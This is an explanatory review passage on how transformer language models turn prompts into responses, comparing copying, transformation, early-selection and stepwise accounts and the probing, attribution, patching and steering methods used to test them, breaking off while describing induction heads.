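# How language models produce responses from prompts: competing accounts and the evidence from probing, attribution and intervention

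## From prompt to response: the question and the four accounts

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants produce their answers by running such a network repeatedly, adding one piece of text each time. Engineers design the training but not the steps by which the finished model gets from a prompt to a response, so researchers have to recover those steps by examining the network's internals. They have arrived at four competing accounts. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models of up to about 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) and from one closed model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. It is uncertain how far this evidence applies to the largest current systems.

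Suppose a user types this:

> Marta Oyelaran opened the bakery in 1987. Her son took it over in 2009 and moved it to Leeds. In one sentence, who was running the bakery in 1995, and which country is it in now?

A reasonable response would be "Marta Oyelaran was running it in 1995, and it is now in the United Kingdom." To produce it, a model has to get several things right, starting with whether to answer at all. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on when models hold back, distinguishes three grounds for not answering: the question may have no answer, the model may lack confidence in one, or answering may conflict with human values. If the question asked about 1980 instead of 1995, the passage would not support an answer, so the careful response would be to decline. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of models on unanswerable questions, counts both "I don't know" and a reply that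 points out a flaw in the question as declining. If the user had asked for help poisoning the bread, the right response would be to refuse, whether or not the model knew the answer.

The response also has a particular form (one sentence, in English) and wording. The passage contains the name "Marta Oyelaran" but doesn't state that she was still in charge in 1995, which follows from the two dates. "United Kingdom" appears nowhere in the prompt, so it has to come from something the model learned about Leeds during training.

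### Through the transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words; an unusual surname like Oyelaran probably becomes several. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and from those vectors it eventually computes a probability for each possible next token. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, start from the chain rule of probability, which for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ reads

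$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(y_t \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

This identity holds for any distribution over sentences, even one produced by a writer who has the whole sentence in mind before starting. So the fact that a model emits one token at a time doesn't show that it works out the response one token at a time.

Each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, and every layer of the network adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling, as

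$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attn stands for the layer's attention heads and MLP for its multi-layer perceptron. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer writes there remains available to later layers unless some layer deletes it.

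Attention heads are the only parts that move information from one position to another. At position $i$, a head compares a "query" vector from that position with a "key" vector from every position up to and including $i$. The better the match, the more weight $a_{i,j}$ the head gives to position $j$. It then adds up what it reads from those positions, in proportion to the weights, and writes the sum into the stream at $i$:

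$$a_{i,j}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{output}_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{i,j}\,x_j W_{OV}.$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream as it enters the layer, $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors, and softmax turns a set of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The matrix $W_{QK}$ determines where the head reads from, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable. For example, two heads could both read from "Marta", but one might write something that raises the score of that name while the other writes something closer to "the founder, a person". Much of the dispute between the copying and transformation accounts is about which kind of writing matters.

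An attention head cannot read from later positions. In the bakery prompt, the passage comes before the question, so the question cannot affect the vectors at "Marta" and "Leeds". Any computation that depends on the question must happen at the question's tokens or later.

The MLPs process each position separately. Ferrando and colleagues describe an MLP as a kind of memory in which each neuron detects some pattern in the residual stream and, when the pattern is present, adds an associated vector. Barez and colleagues note that MLPs often retrieve facts, while attention routes information. If so, an MLP at the "Leeds" position might add a vector that represents the United Kingdom, and an attention head would carry it to the later position where it is needed for the response.

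After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The software then either draws a token at random from that distribution or takes the most likely one. Since every component only adds to the residual stream and the final matrix is linear, each logit is a sum of contributions from every head and MLP, again leaving out the rescaling. Researchers rely heavily on this when they try to identify which component produced a word.

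The software then appends the new token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Hugging Face's *Caching*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains that the keys and values (the vectors that heads read) of earlier tokens never change, so the program stores them and passes only the newest token through the network. When the model is about to produce "United", the keys and values for the whole passage are still stored at every layer, along with those for "Marta Oyelaran was running it in 1995", and the model can consult the prompt again by reading them.

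### The chat template and the last prompt position

Training usually begins with a huge corpus of text and produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given the bakery prompt, a base model might answer the question, or it might add another comprehension question, as a worksheet would. Further training on conversations produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, both kinds of model still only "continue a sequence of tokens", but for instruction-tuned models the sequence has a particular layout.

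The chat template wraps each message in special tokens that show who is speaking and where the message stops. Templates differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face gives the example of two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B, that mark messages differently. Most templates finish with tokens that open the assistant's turn. If a developer leaves these out, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. A developer can also write the opening of the reply, such as the first characters of a structured data file, and the model will continue from there.

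Some recent models add more. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) lists what comes before the first meaningful token in a range of models. For Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.6-27B with reasoning mode off, it is the assistant marker followed by an empty pair of tags where the reasoning would have gone. The first word depends on all of this context. With reasoning mode on, "before the first word" becomes ambiguous, because the model may write pages of reasoning before the first word of the answer.

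In many templates, the last token of the prompt is a marker or a line break that is the same for every user and every question, so by itself it carries no information about bakeries. But the model computes the first response token from the residual stream at this position, so anything in the prompt that affects that token must have reached this vector by the top layer. This makes the position an obvious place to look for anything the model has settled about its response in advance, and many researchers apply probes (small classifiers that read a property from a model's activations) there.

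Later words in the response can draw on every position in the prompt, not only the last. As Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) explain in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, each layer at a given position takes its input from the layer below, at that position and all earlier ones. Something the model computes at the last prompt position can therefore influence the tenth word of the response in two ways. Attention heads at later positions can read it directly, or it can change the first token, which all later text depends on. The top layer's output can influence later words only through the first token, because no attention head reads from it.

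### Four accounts

According to the copying account, a model builds its response mainly by finding tokens or words in the prompt and copying them into the output. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed a mechanism called the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. They also allowed for a "fuzzy" version, in which the earlier text only has to be similar.

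According to the transformation account, the model forms a compact representation of the task and applies it to the prompt's content. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) write this as $T([S,x])=f(x;\mathcal{A}(S))$ in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*. One stage of the model $T$ compresses a set of worked examples $S$ into a single vector $\mathcal{A}(S)$, and a later stage $f$ uses that vector to handle the new case $x$ without going back to the examples.

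According to the early-selection account, the model selects the type of response and some of its content before it generates the first response token. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that the model's activations over the prompt already encode attributes of the whole response, such as its length or the multiple-choice answer it ends with.

On the stepwise account, no stored choice governs the response, because the model uses the prompt and its own output again at every token. Signs of foresight are then a by-product, arising because the features most useful for the current token happen to be the ones needed for later tokens too. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call this "breadcrumbs" in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*

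The copying and transformation accounts grew out of research on in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a pattern from its prompt without a change to its weights. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compare them as rival explanations of that ability. Under the copying account, attention heads find and copy relevant tokens. Under the transformation account, the activations of certain heads encode the task (the source of what researchers call function vectors). Applying either account to whole responses takes an extra assumption, because a chat request like the one about the bakery contains no worked examples, and Hendel and colleagues studied only tasks with one-token answers.

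Copying and transformation concern how the content of a response comes about, while early selection and stepwise production concern when, so either of the first two accounts is compatible with either of the last two. For example, a model could select the name Marta Oyelaran before it writes anything and then copy it, or it could copy the name without having selected it in advance. Copying and transformation can also both contribute to one response, or even one word, since an inferred task ("give the person in charge at that date") could determine which name a copying head copies. These two accounts conflict only over which process contributes more.

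Early selection and stepwise production contradict each other, at least about any single feature of a response. A model could still store the choice to answer and work out the wording as it goes. That mixture would support early selection, which requires only that the type of response and some of its content be selected early, and would count against the strict stepwise account.

### What divides them

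The copying and transformation accounts both predict that "Marta Oyelaran" will appear in the prompt and the response, so seeing the name in both settles very little. The accounts disagree about what the response depends on, so it would help to know which components the model cannot do without.

Early decision is harder to distinguish from stepwise production, and the training objective does not settle which one occurs. Training a model only to predict the next token can still lead it to prepare for later ones. Rofin and colleagues explain that errors at later positions send a training signal back through attention to the activations at earlier positions, so training can reward a computation that is useful only later. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) treats the question as one of degree. Later tokens depend on both the prompt and what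 the model has written so far, but it is unknown how much computation the model does for them in advance.

A later word can also be predictable from the model's activations before the model has chosen it. Suppose a probe at the last prompt position could tell that the response will end in "United Kingdom". The country is predictable because Leeds is in the prompt, so the model may still work it out only when it gets there, as the stepwise account holds. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) give the example of a model that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose output a probe could predict far ahead even though no planning is involved. They speak of planning only where an internal representation of the later word causes the model to produce both that word and earlier words that allow it to follow. In the bakery response, "in the United Kingdom" needs "the" and "in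 England" does not, so a representation of "United Kingdom" that caused the model to produce both "the" and "United Kingdom" would meet their standard. The early-selection account requires only a stored choice that causes what comes later, whether or not that choice also shapes the words in between.

The accounts also differ on whether an answer comes from the prompt or from memory. Answering from knowledge in the weights is called parametric recall. "United Kingdom" is a clear example, since the model could not have copied those words from the prompt. The transformation account can accommodate this answer because the task that the model applies may itself draw on stored knowledge; Hendel and colleagues include tasks such as naming a country's capital. Cases where the prompt and memory disagree are more difficult. If the passage had said that Leeds is in France, a copied answer would be "France"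 and a recalled one would be "the United Kingdom". A model that had correctly inferred the task "name the country" could still give either.

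## How the accounts are tested: probes, attribution and intervention

Researchers cannot decide between the four accounts from the response alone, so they read properties from the model's activations (probing), score how much each part of the prompt or network contributed to the output (attribution), or change something and run the model again (intervention). These kinds of evidence are easy to confuse. In particular, a model may not use a property that researchers can read from its activations.

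### Probes

Suppose researchers suspect that a model has settled on refusing before it writes anything. They run it on a few thousand prompts, note whether it refuses each one, and save the residual-stream vector $h$ at the last prompt position in some layer. They then train a linear probe to predict the outcome from the vector:

$$\hat{y}=\mathrm{softmax}(Ah+b).$$

The matrix $A$ has one row of weights for each label, here "refuses" and "complies", and $b$ holds an offset for each label. Training changes only $A$ and $b$, not the language model. The researchers then measure the probe's accuracy on prompts they held back from training. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a probe with two labels amounts to a single direction in activation space. That direction is a natural candidate for how the model represents the property, and researchers can then remove it or add more of it.

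High accuracy may owe more to the probe than to the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that a flexible enough probe, given enough training data, can learn any task from vectors that preserve the input. To measure this they devised control tasks. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, where the probe must label each word as one of 45 types, such as a singular noun. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "bakery" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. They then defined

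$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

On ELMo, a 2018 non-transformer language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the second could learn almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes.

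The choice of measure can also change where a property seems to be. A linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. This matters for studies that use probes to find the layer at which a model "decides".

Control tasks assume that a model's vectors contain nothing relevant to random labels. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) traces a conflict in its results to this assumption. The paper tested a method that draws a property out of a model with a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, which would make it an unselective probe, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The assumption is weak because a random tag depends on which word it belongs to, and the vectors usually preserve the word's identity.

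When a probe predicts a property of a whole response, each prompt has one label, so the obvious control is to shuffle the labels across prompts. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied a version of this to small models trained on formal puzzles. On a puzzle that asks whether a count is odd or even, probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50% expected by chance, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. Such a result rules out memorisation by the probe, but the probe could still be using a shortcut. For example, a refusal probe could be responding to the word "poison", which often precedes a refusal whether or not the model has computed that outcome yet. To exclude this, researchers need prompts that contain the word but don't lead to a refusal, such as a question about how to store rat poison safely.

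A probe that passes all these checks still establishes only a correlation between activations and labels. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this is no evidence that the model relies on the information, since the residual stream can carry information that no later component reads. Finding out whether the model uses a property takes an intervention, such as erasing the probe's direction and seeing whether the output changes. Even this may be inconclusive. As the subtitle of *Refit the Probe* puts it, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test". A model can represent the same property along several directions, and a new probe trained after the erasure may find it again.

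### Attribution to the prompt

Attribution to the prompt works backwards from a response to the text that led to it. The simplest score comes from leaving out one span of the prompt at a time:

$$\tau_i=\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt})-\log p(\text{response}\mid\text{prompt without span } i).$$

After deleting a span from the prompt, researchers compute the probability the model assigns to the original response, rather than generating a new one. A score of zero means the deletion did not change that probability, and a large positive score means it made the response much less likely.

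The numbers in this example are invented. A user gives a model the bakery passage and asks only which country the bakery is in now, and the model gives the response "The United Kingdom" a probability of 0.80. Deleting the sentence about Leeds, the only relevant one, cuts this to 0.10. The score is $\ln 0.80-\ln 0.10=2.08$, so the sentence matters. In a longer prompt, the sentence about Leeds appears twice, and the response again has a probability of 0.80. Deleting either copy alone leaves 0.78, for a score of 0.03, so neither copy appears to matter. But deleting both leaves 0.05, for a score of 2.77. Leave-one-out scores can therefore miss information that the prompt supplies twice.

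Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many spans at once. Their method makes a series of shortened prompts, keeping or dropping each sentence at random with equal odds, and records the probability $f(v)$ of the original response under each one. Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ stayed in and 0 if it did not. The method then fits a simple stand-in for the model, known as a surrogate:

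$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_i w_i v_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score for sentence $i$. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalises the total size of the weights, so most of them end up at zero. This suits the problem because a response usually depends on only a few sentences, and it keeps the number of runs low. In one of the paper's examples, a question about the weather in Antarctica, 32 shortened prompts were enough to score 98 sentences for Llama-3-8B.

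The surrogate handles the duplicated sentence better than leave-one-out does. With the invented numbers above, and ignoring the penalty, each copy gets a weight of about 2.2, because both copies are missing in a quarter of the runs. But a linear model cannot represent the fact that either copy alone is enough, so the fitted surrogate predicts a probability of 0.56 with one copy present, when the true figure is 0.78. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that their method will fail in this situation, and they suggest checking the surrogate against shortened prompts that it was not fitted to.

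Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. Without the first sentence of the bakery passage, "Her son" no longer refers to anyone. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the prompt at its full length and averages over all the tokens that could have stood in a given token's place, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it.

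Attribution can also give the prompt a low score when its information reached the response through the model's own earlier words, a problem that bears directly on the stepwise account. Cohen-Wang and colleagues note that if a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the second sentence may get no attribution to the prompt, because the model can work out the age from the first. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) studied the same effect across whole conversations, where a model may read a customer's details in one turn, summarise them in another, and act on the summary later. They compared ordinary attribution, applied once to the final text, with a version that repeats the process on each earlier turn it finds. Across four open models, the single pass recovered 11–38% of the original sources and the repeated version 82–94%.

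Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish text that *causes* a model to make a statement from text that merely supports the statement, and their scores measure the former. If a model can produce an answer from its training alone, a passage that states the answer may score close to zero. A high score does not show whether the model copied the text or transformed it. For example, the sentence about Leeds can score highly for "The United Kingdom" even though the model did not copy those words from it.

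#### Cost, and whether scores carry over between models

Computing exact leave-one-out scores takes one run of the model for each span, plus one for the full prompt. For long documents, this can take far more computation than writing the response. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces the computation by a factor of more than 300. It reuses stored keys and values for text before the deletion, scores whole paragraphs first and then scores spans only within the promising ones, and uses a small model's scores to approximate a large one's. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages, the scores of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the correlation was still 0.88 for a 1-billion-parameter model.

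*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee rather than a heuristic. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues let each token's presence vary continuously from on to off, and they assume that the effects of varying many tokens together shrink quickly, a condition they call stability. Under this assumption, they prove that achieving an error of about $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ evaluations, regardless of prompt length, and that no algorithm of the general kind they consider can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their measurements on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model were consistent with stability, but it is unclear whether much larger models satisfy the condition.

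*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any open model can explain any other, as the correlations that Liu and colleagues found might suggest. Eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families answered yes-or-no questions about a passage, and the team measured how far deleting each sentence shifted each model's odds of "yes" against "no". They compared models using $r^2$, the share of variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's accounts for. The median $r^2$ over pairs of models was 0.718 for the answers themselves, 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences, and only 0.168 for the effects of deleting single words. For reference, shuffling the sentence scores gave 0.175, and repeated measurements of the same model agreed at 0.913 or better.

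Part of the gap between 0.718 and 0.451 arises because models that answer correctly agree on the answers, whatever their reasons. Among questions whose true answer was "no", agreement on the strength of the answer fell to 0.407, slightly below agreement on the deletions. Still, 0.451 is a weak basis for conclusions. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters reached 0.826, but Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion reached only 0.561, so models from the same family do not necessarily agree closely.

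The two sets of results probably differ because the questions were different. Liu and colleagues used prompts in which a few sentences matter a great deal, and agreement is highest on such prompts. Qwen 2.5-14B identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time when one sentence strongly supported Qwen's own answer, and 47% of the time on the remaining prompts. Results from open models are therefore a reasonable guide to a closed model when the prompt contains an obvious source for the answer, but a much weaker one otherwise.

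Chlenski and colleagues also found that the models agreed closely on which parts of the prompt received attention, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904, but average attention weights predicted almost nothing about the effects of deletion (0.002). A diagram showing that a model attends to "Marta Oyelaran" is therefore poor evidence that the name affected the response. The copying account needs evidence about what the attention heads write and whether that affects the response.

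### Attribution to components

Each logit is a sum of contributions from every attention head and MLP, so researchers can ask how much any one of them added. For component $c$ and token $w$, direct logit attribution is

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c,w)=f^c(x)\,W_U[:,w],$$

where $f^c(x)$ is the vector that the component adds at the last position and $W_U[:,w]$ is the column of the final matrix that belongs to $w$. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. Researchers therefore often compare two candidates, for example how much a head favours "Marta" over "Her", which could begin "Her son".

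Ferrando and colleagues describe a finer version that splits a head's contribution by the position it reads from. The part due to position $j$ is $a_{n,j}\,x_jW_{OV}W_U[:,w]$, where $n$ is the last position. If a head reads from "Marta" in the passage and this quantity is large for the token "Marta", then the head is raising the score of the word it reads, as the copying account predicts.

Direct logit attribution leaves out any effect a component has by changing the input of later components. For example, an MLP that adds information about the United Kingdom at the "Leeds" position contributes nothing directly at the last position. A head that identifies the task early may score close to zero if it affects the output only through later heads. The method can therefore make the components that produce the final word look like the whole mechanism, which favours the copying account.

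#### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph tries to include the intermediate steps. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the version that Anthropic applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method begins with the MLPs. A single MLP neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. The team therefore trained a larger set of artificial units, called features, to reproduce what the MLPs do while only a few of them are active at a time. This trained replacement is a transcoder. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

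$$a^{\ell}=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}),\qquad \hat{y}^{\ell}=\sum_{\ell'\le \ell}W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of the features at layer $\ell$, JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's approximation to the real MLP output $y^{\ell}$. Training rewards accurate approximation and penalises feature activity. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about a hundred were active at each token position.

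Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test excluded easy cases, in which the original was at least 80% confident, but the replacement was still far from a faithful copy.

Ameisen and colleagues then correct the replacement model for one prompt at a time. At every layer and position they add back the error $y^{\ell}-\hat{y}^{\ell}$, and they fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at their values from the original model. On that prompt, the corrected replacement gives exactly the same output as the original, though they caution that it may use different mechanisms to produce it.

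Fixing these values makes the interactions between features linear, so each one has a definite size. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from it to the target, whether along the residual stream or through attention heads. The edges that arrive at a feature sum to its input before the threshold. Tokens of the prompt and error terms are also nodes in the graph, and the candidate next tokens are its endpoints.

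The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Pruning keeps only the nodes and edges that strongly affect the output, directly or indirectly. With the usual settings, this removes about nine in ten nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group similar features and label each group.

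One worked example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The graph has a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote its first letter, and then to features that promote "DAG". The word "National" has very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the attention heads attend, which their method does not explain.

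The most serious limitation for comparing the four accounts is that the attention weights are fixed, so a graph can show which information a head moved but not why it read from that position. In the bakery prompt, the hard part is choosing between Marta Oyelaran and her son. If an attention head makes the choice by reading from one name and not the other, the graph shows the name being copied to the end of the prompt but not the choice. A transformation that selects what to copy could then look like plain copying.

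Error nodes also limit attribution graphs because no edges lead into them. A path that reaches one stops there, and whatever the transcoder failed to capture remains unexplained. A review of attribution graphs by researchers from several laboratories, including Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reports that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" for anyone to trace the important steps. The review also cautions that each graph covers one prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds in general, and that transcoders can break up a regular structure. Other research has found evidence that transformers place numbers along a helix and add by rotating, whereas graphs of the same task show something like a lookup table.

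Anthropic has released tools for applying the method to open models, and the review reports that other groups have reproduced many of the original findings, though mostly in small models and on simpler behaviour. Interpretation remains somewhat subjective. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier work for relying on "ad-hoc human interpretation" of each feature. They built graphs from ordinary MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and automated both the grouping of neurons and the labelling of the groups. To score a label, they had a language model use it to predict how the group would behave. On a task about state capitals, automatic labels predicted which input tokens would matter about as well as human labels did (average correlations of 0.774 against 0.779), and they predicted effects on the output better (0.812 against 0.648).

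An attribution graph is best treated as a detailed hypothesis. Ameisen and colleagues tested theirs by pushing the original model's activations along a feature's direction and comparing the resulting changes with the graph's predictions. The changes mostly matched the predictions qualitatively.

### Interventions

An intervention replaces the output of some component while the model runs, and lets everything downstream respond. In the notation that Ferrando and colleagues use, the effect of component $c$ on input $x$ is

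$$\mathrm{diff}\big(f(x),\;f(x\mid do(f^c(x)=\tilde{h}))\big),$$

where $f(x)$ is the ordinary output, $\tilde{h}$ is the replacement and diff is some measure of change, such as the drop in the logit for "Marta". The methods differ mainly in what they use as $\tilde{h}$.

**Ablation** removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero, which is simple but can push the model into a state it never reaches in normal use, so the resulting damage reveals little about the component's role. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a set of prompts, which keeps activations closer to normal. But if all the prompts call for the same task, the average still contains the component's information about that task, and mean ablation removes only what is specific to one prompt. A researcher could then conclude that the component doesn't help represent the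 task, even though the ablation left that information in place.

In **activation patching**, $\tilde{h}$ comes from a run on another prompt. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate this with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Putting an MLP output from the Paris run into the Rome run changes the prediction from Italy to France, so that output must carry information about the country. In the bakery case, a researcher could run the prompt with Lyon in place of Leeds, save the activations, and insert them one at a time into the original run until the answer becomes "France".

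Patching can go in either direction. Inserting an activation from the altered run into the original run tests whether the original answer depends on that component. Inserting an activation from the original run into the altered run tests whether the component is enough to restore the original answer. The two tests can give different results. For example, if two heads carry the same information, either may be enough to restore the answer, while neither is necessary for it.

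Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Leeds and Lyon are in different countries, but the task in both prompts is to name the country. A component that represents this task would do the same thing in both runs, so patching would miss it. To find such a component, researchers need two prompts with the same passage and different questions. The choice of prompts therefore depends on the account being tested, and prompts that differ in content are suited to tracing copied material.

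Patching can also target a single direction, which makes it useful for following up a probe. If $u$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length one, then

$$h'=h-(h\cdot u)\,u+(\tilde{h}\cdot u)\,u$$

replaces the part of $h$ that lies along $u$ with the matching part from the other run and leaves the rest alone. If the output changes as predicted, the direction has a causal effect as well as being readable.

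**Path patching** measures a change's effect along chosen routes through the network, whereas ordinary patching measures its total effect. The change reaches only selected later components, while the others receive their original input. This can separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through a later MLP, which direct logit attribution leaves out. Path patching is also useful for testing the early-selection account, but researchers have to hold the first nine words of the response fixed and measure the effect on the tenth, because a change at the last prompt position can otherwise reach the tenth word by altering the first.

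**Steering** adds a vector to the activations instead of replacing them:

$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

The vector $v$ might be a probe's direction, or the average difference between activations on prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. If adding $v$ makes the model refuse harmless requests, the direction is sufficient to cause refusal at that strength. This doesn't show that the model uses the direction when it refuses without the intervention, because a large enough addition can produce behaviour through a mechanism that ordinary prompts never activate.

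#### Random controls and self-repair

Nearly any sufficiently large change to a network will harm its output. If ablating twenty suspected copying heads ruins the bakery answer, researchers also need to ablate twenty random heads, preferably from the same layers, and compare the results. For steering, the equivalent control is a random vector of the same length as $v$. Researchers should also test other abilities, because a model might stop answering questions about Leeds only because it can no longer write English.

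A small effect can also mislead, because later components may compensate for the one that was ablated. Researchers call this self-repair, and Ferrando and colleagues list it among the main obstacles to interpreting interventions. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that one head adds 3.0 to the logit for "Marta" and two later heads add 0.5 between them. When researchers ablate the first head, the later two add 2.5 between them. The logit falls by only 1.0, so the ablation alone would understate the first head's direct contribution by a factor of three.

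Self-repair inside the network poses the same problem as a duplicated sentence. The original run did rely on the head, and the ablation shows only that the model can work without it. Self-repair therefore weakens any argument that a process, whether copying or transformation, is unimportant because the model still works without it. Researchers can ablate several components together, much as they would delete both copies of a sentence. They can also hold later components at their original values, so that these cannot compensate for the ablation, and compare the result with the ordinary ablation. A large difference between the two is a sign of self-repair.

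| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | That a property is readable from the activations at some layer and position | That the model uses the property |
| Leave-one-out score | How much a response depends on one span when the rest of the prompt stays in place | The importance of information that appears twice, or whether the model copied or transformed it |
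| ContextCite | Roughly which few spans a response depends on, from a small number of runs | Strong interactions between spans, or information that passes through the model's own earlier words |
| Direct logit attribution | Which components directly raise or lower a token's score | Effects that pass through later components |
| Attribution graph | A likely chain of steps on one prompt | Why heads read from certain positions, what lies behind the error nodes, or a general algorithm |
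| Ablation | That the output changes without a component | That a component is unimportant, if others can compensate |
| Activation patching | That a component carries information that differs between two prompts | The role of anything that is the same in both |
| Path patching | Which route through the network an effect takes | Effects along routes that nobody tested |
| Steering | That adding a direction is enough to change behaviour | That the model normally uses that direction |

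## The copying account: responses assembled from the prompt's own words

Text repeats itself a lot. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) reports that in FineWeb-Edu, a popular training corpus, about 60% of tokens also appear in the preceding 4,000 or so. Many of these are words like "the", which a model can often predict without copying. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test on another corpus. It counted a token only if that token had followed the same token earlier in the text, so that a model could predict it by finding the earlier pair and copying the second token. In that corpus, 31.7% of tokens met this test.

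A model that can copy has a large advantage at predicting text. Olsson and colleagues, who made the best-known case for the copying account, hypothesized that induction heads and circuits like them "implement most in-context learning in large models". The hypothesis relies on the fuzzy version of the mechanism, also called "analogical sequence copying", where the token the head promotes only has to be similar to the one that came next.

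### The induction circuit

Suppose a model is answering the bakery question and has just written "Marta". Suppose also that the surname Oyelaran begins with the token "Oy". Two attention heads in different layers can supply that token:

1. At "Oy" in the passage, a previous-token head attends one position back and writes into the residual stream a record that the preceding token was "Marta".
2. At the new "Marta" in the response, an induction head in a later layer forms its query from the current token. The key at "Oy" carries the record left by the first head, so query and key match, and the induction head attends to "Oy".
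3. The induction head's output matrix copies. Whatever token it reads, it raises that token's logit, in this case "Oy".

The model writes "Oy", and the same two heads can supply the rest of the surname. The token that gets copied has almost no say in where the induction head attends, because the match is with the token before it. This is why the circuit works for pairs of tokens that never occurred together in training. It also needs two layers, since the second head depends on what the first has written. (GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, seems to have another version, in which an earlier head passes on the position of the previous "Marta" and the induction head attends one place further along.)

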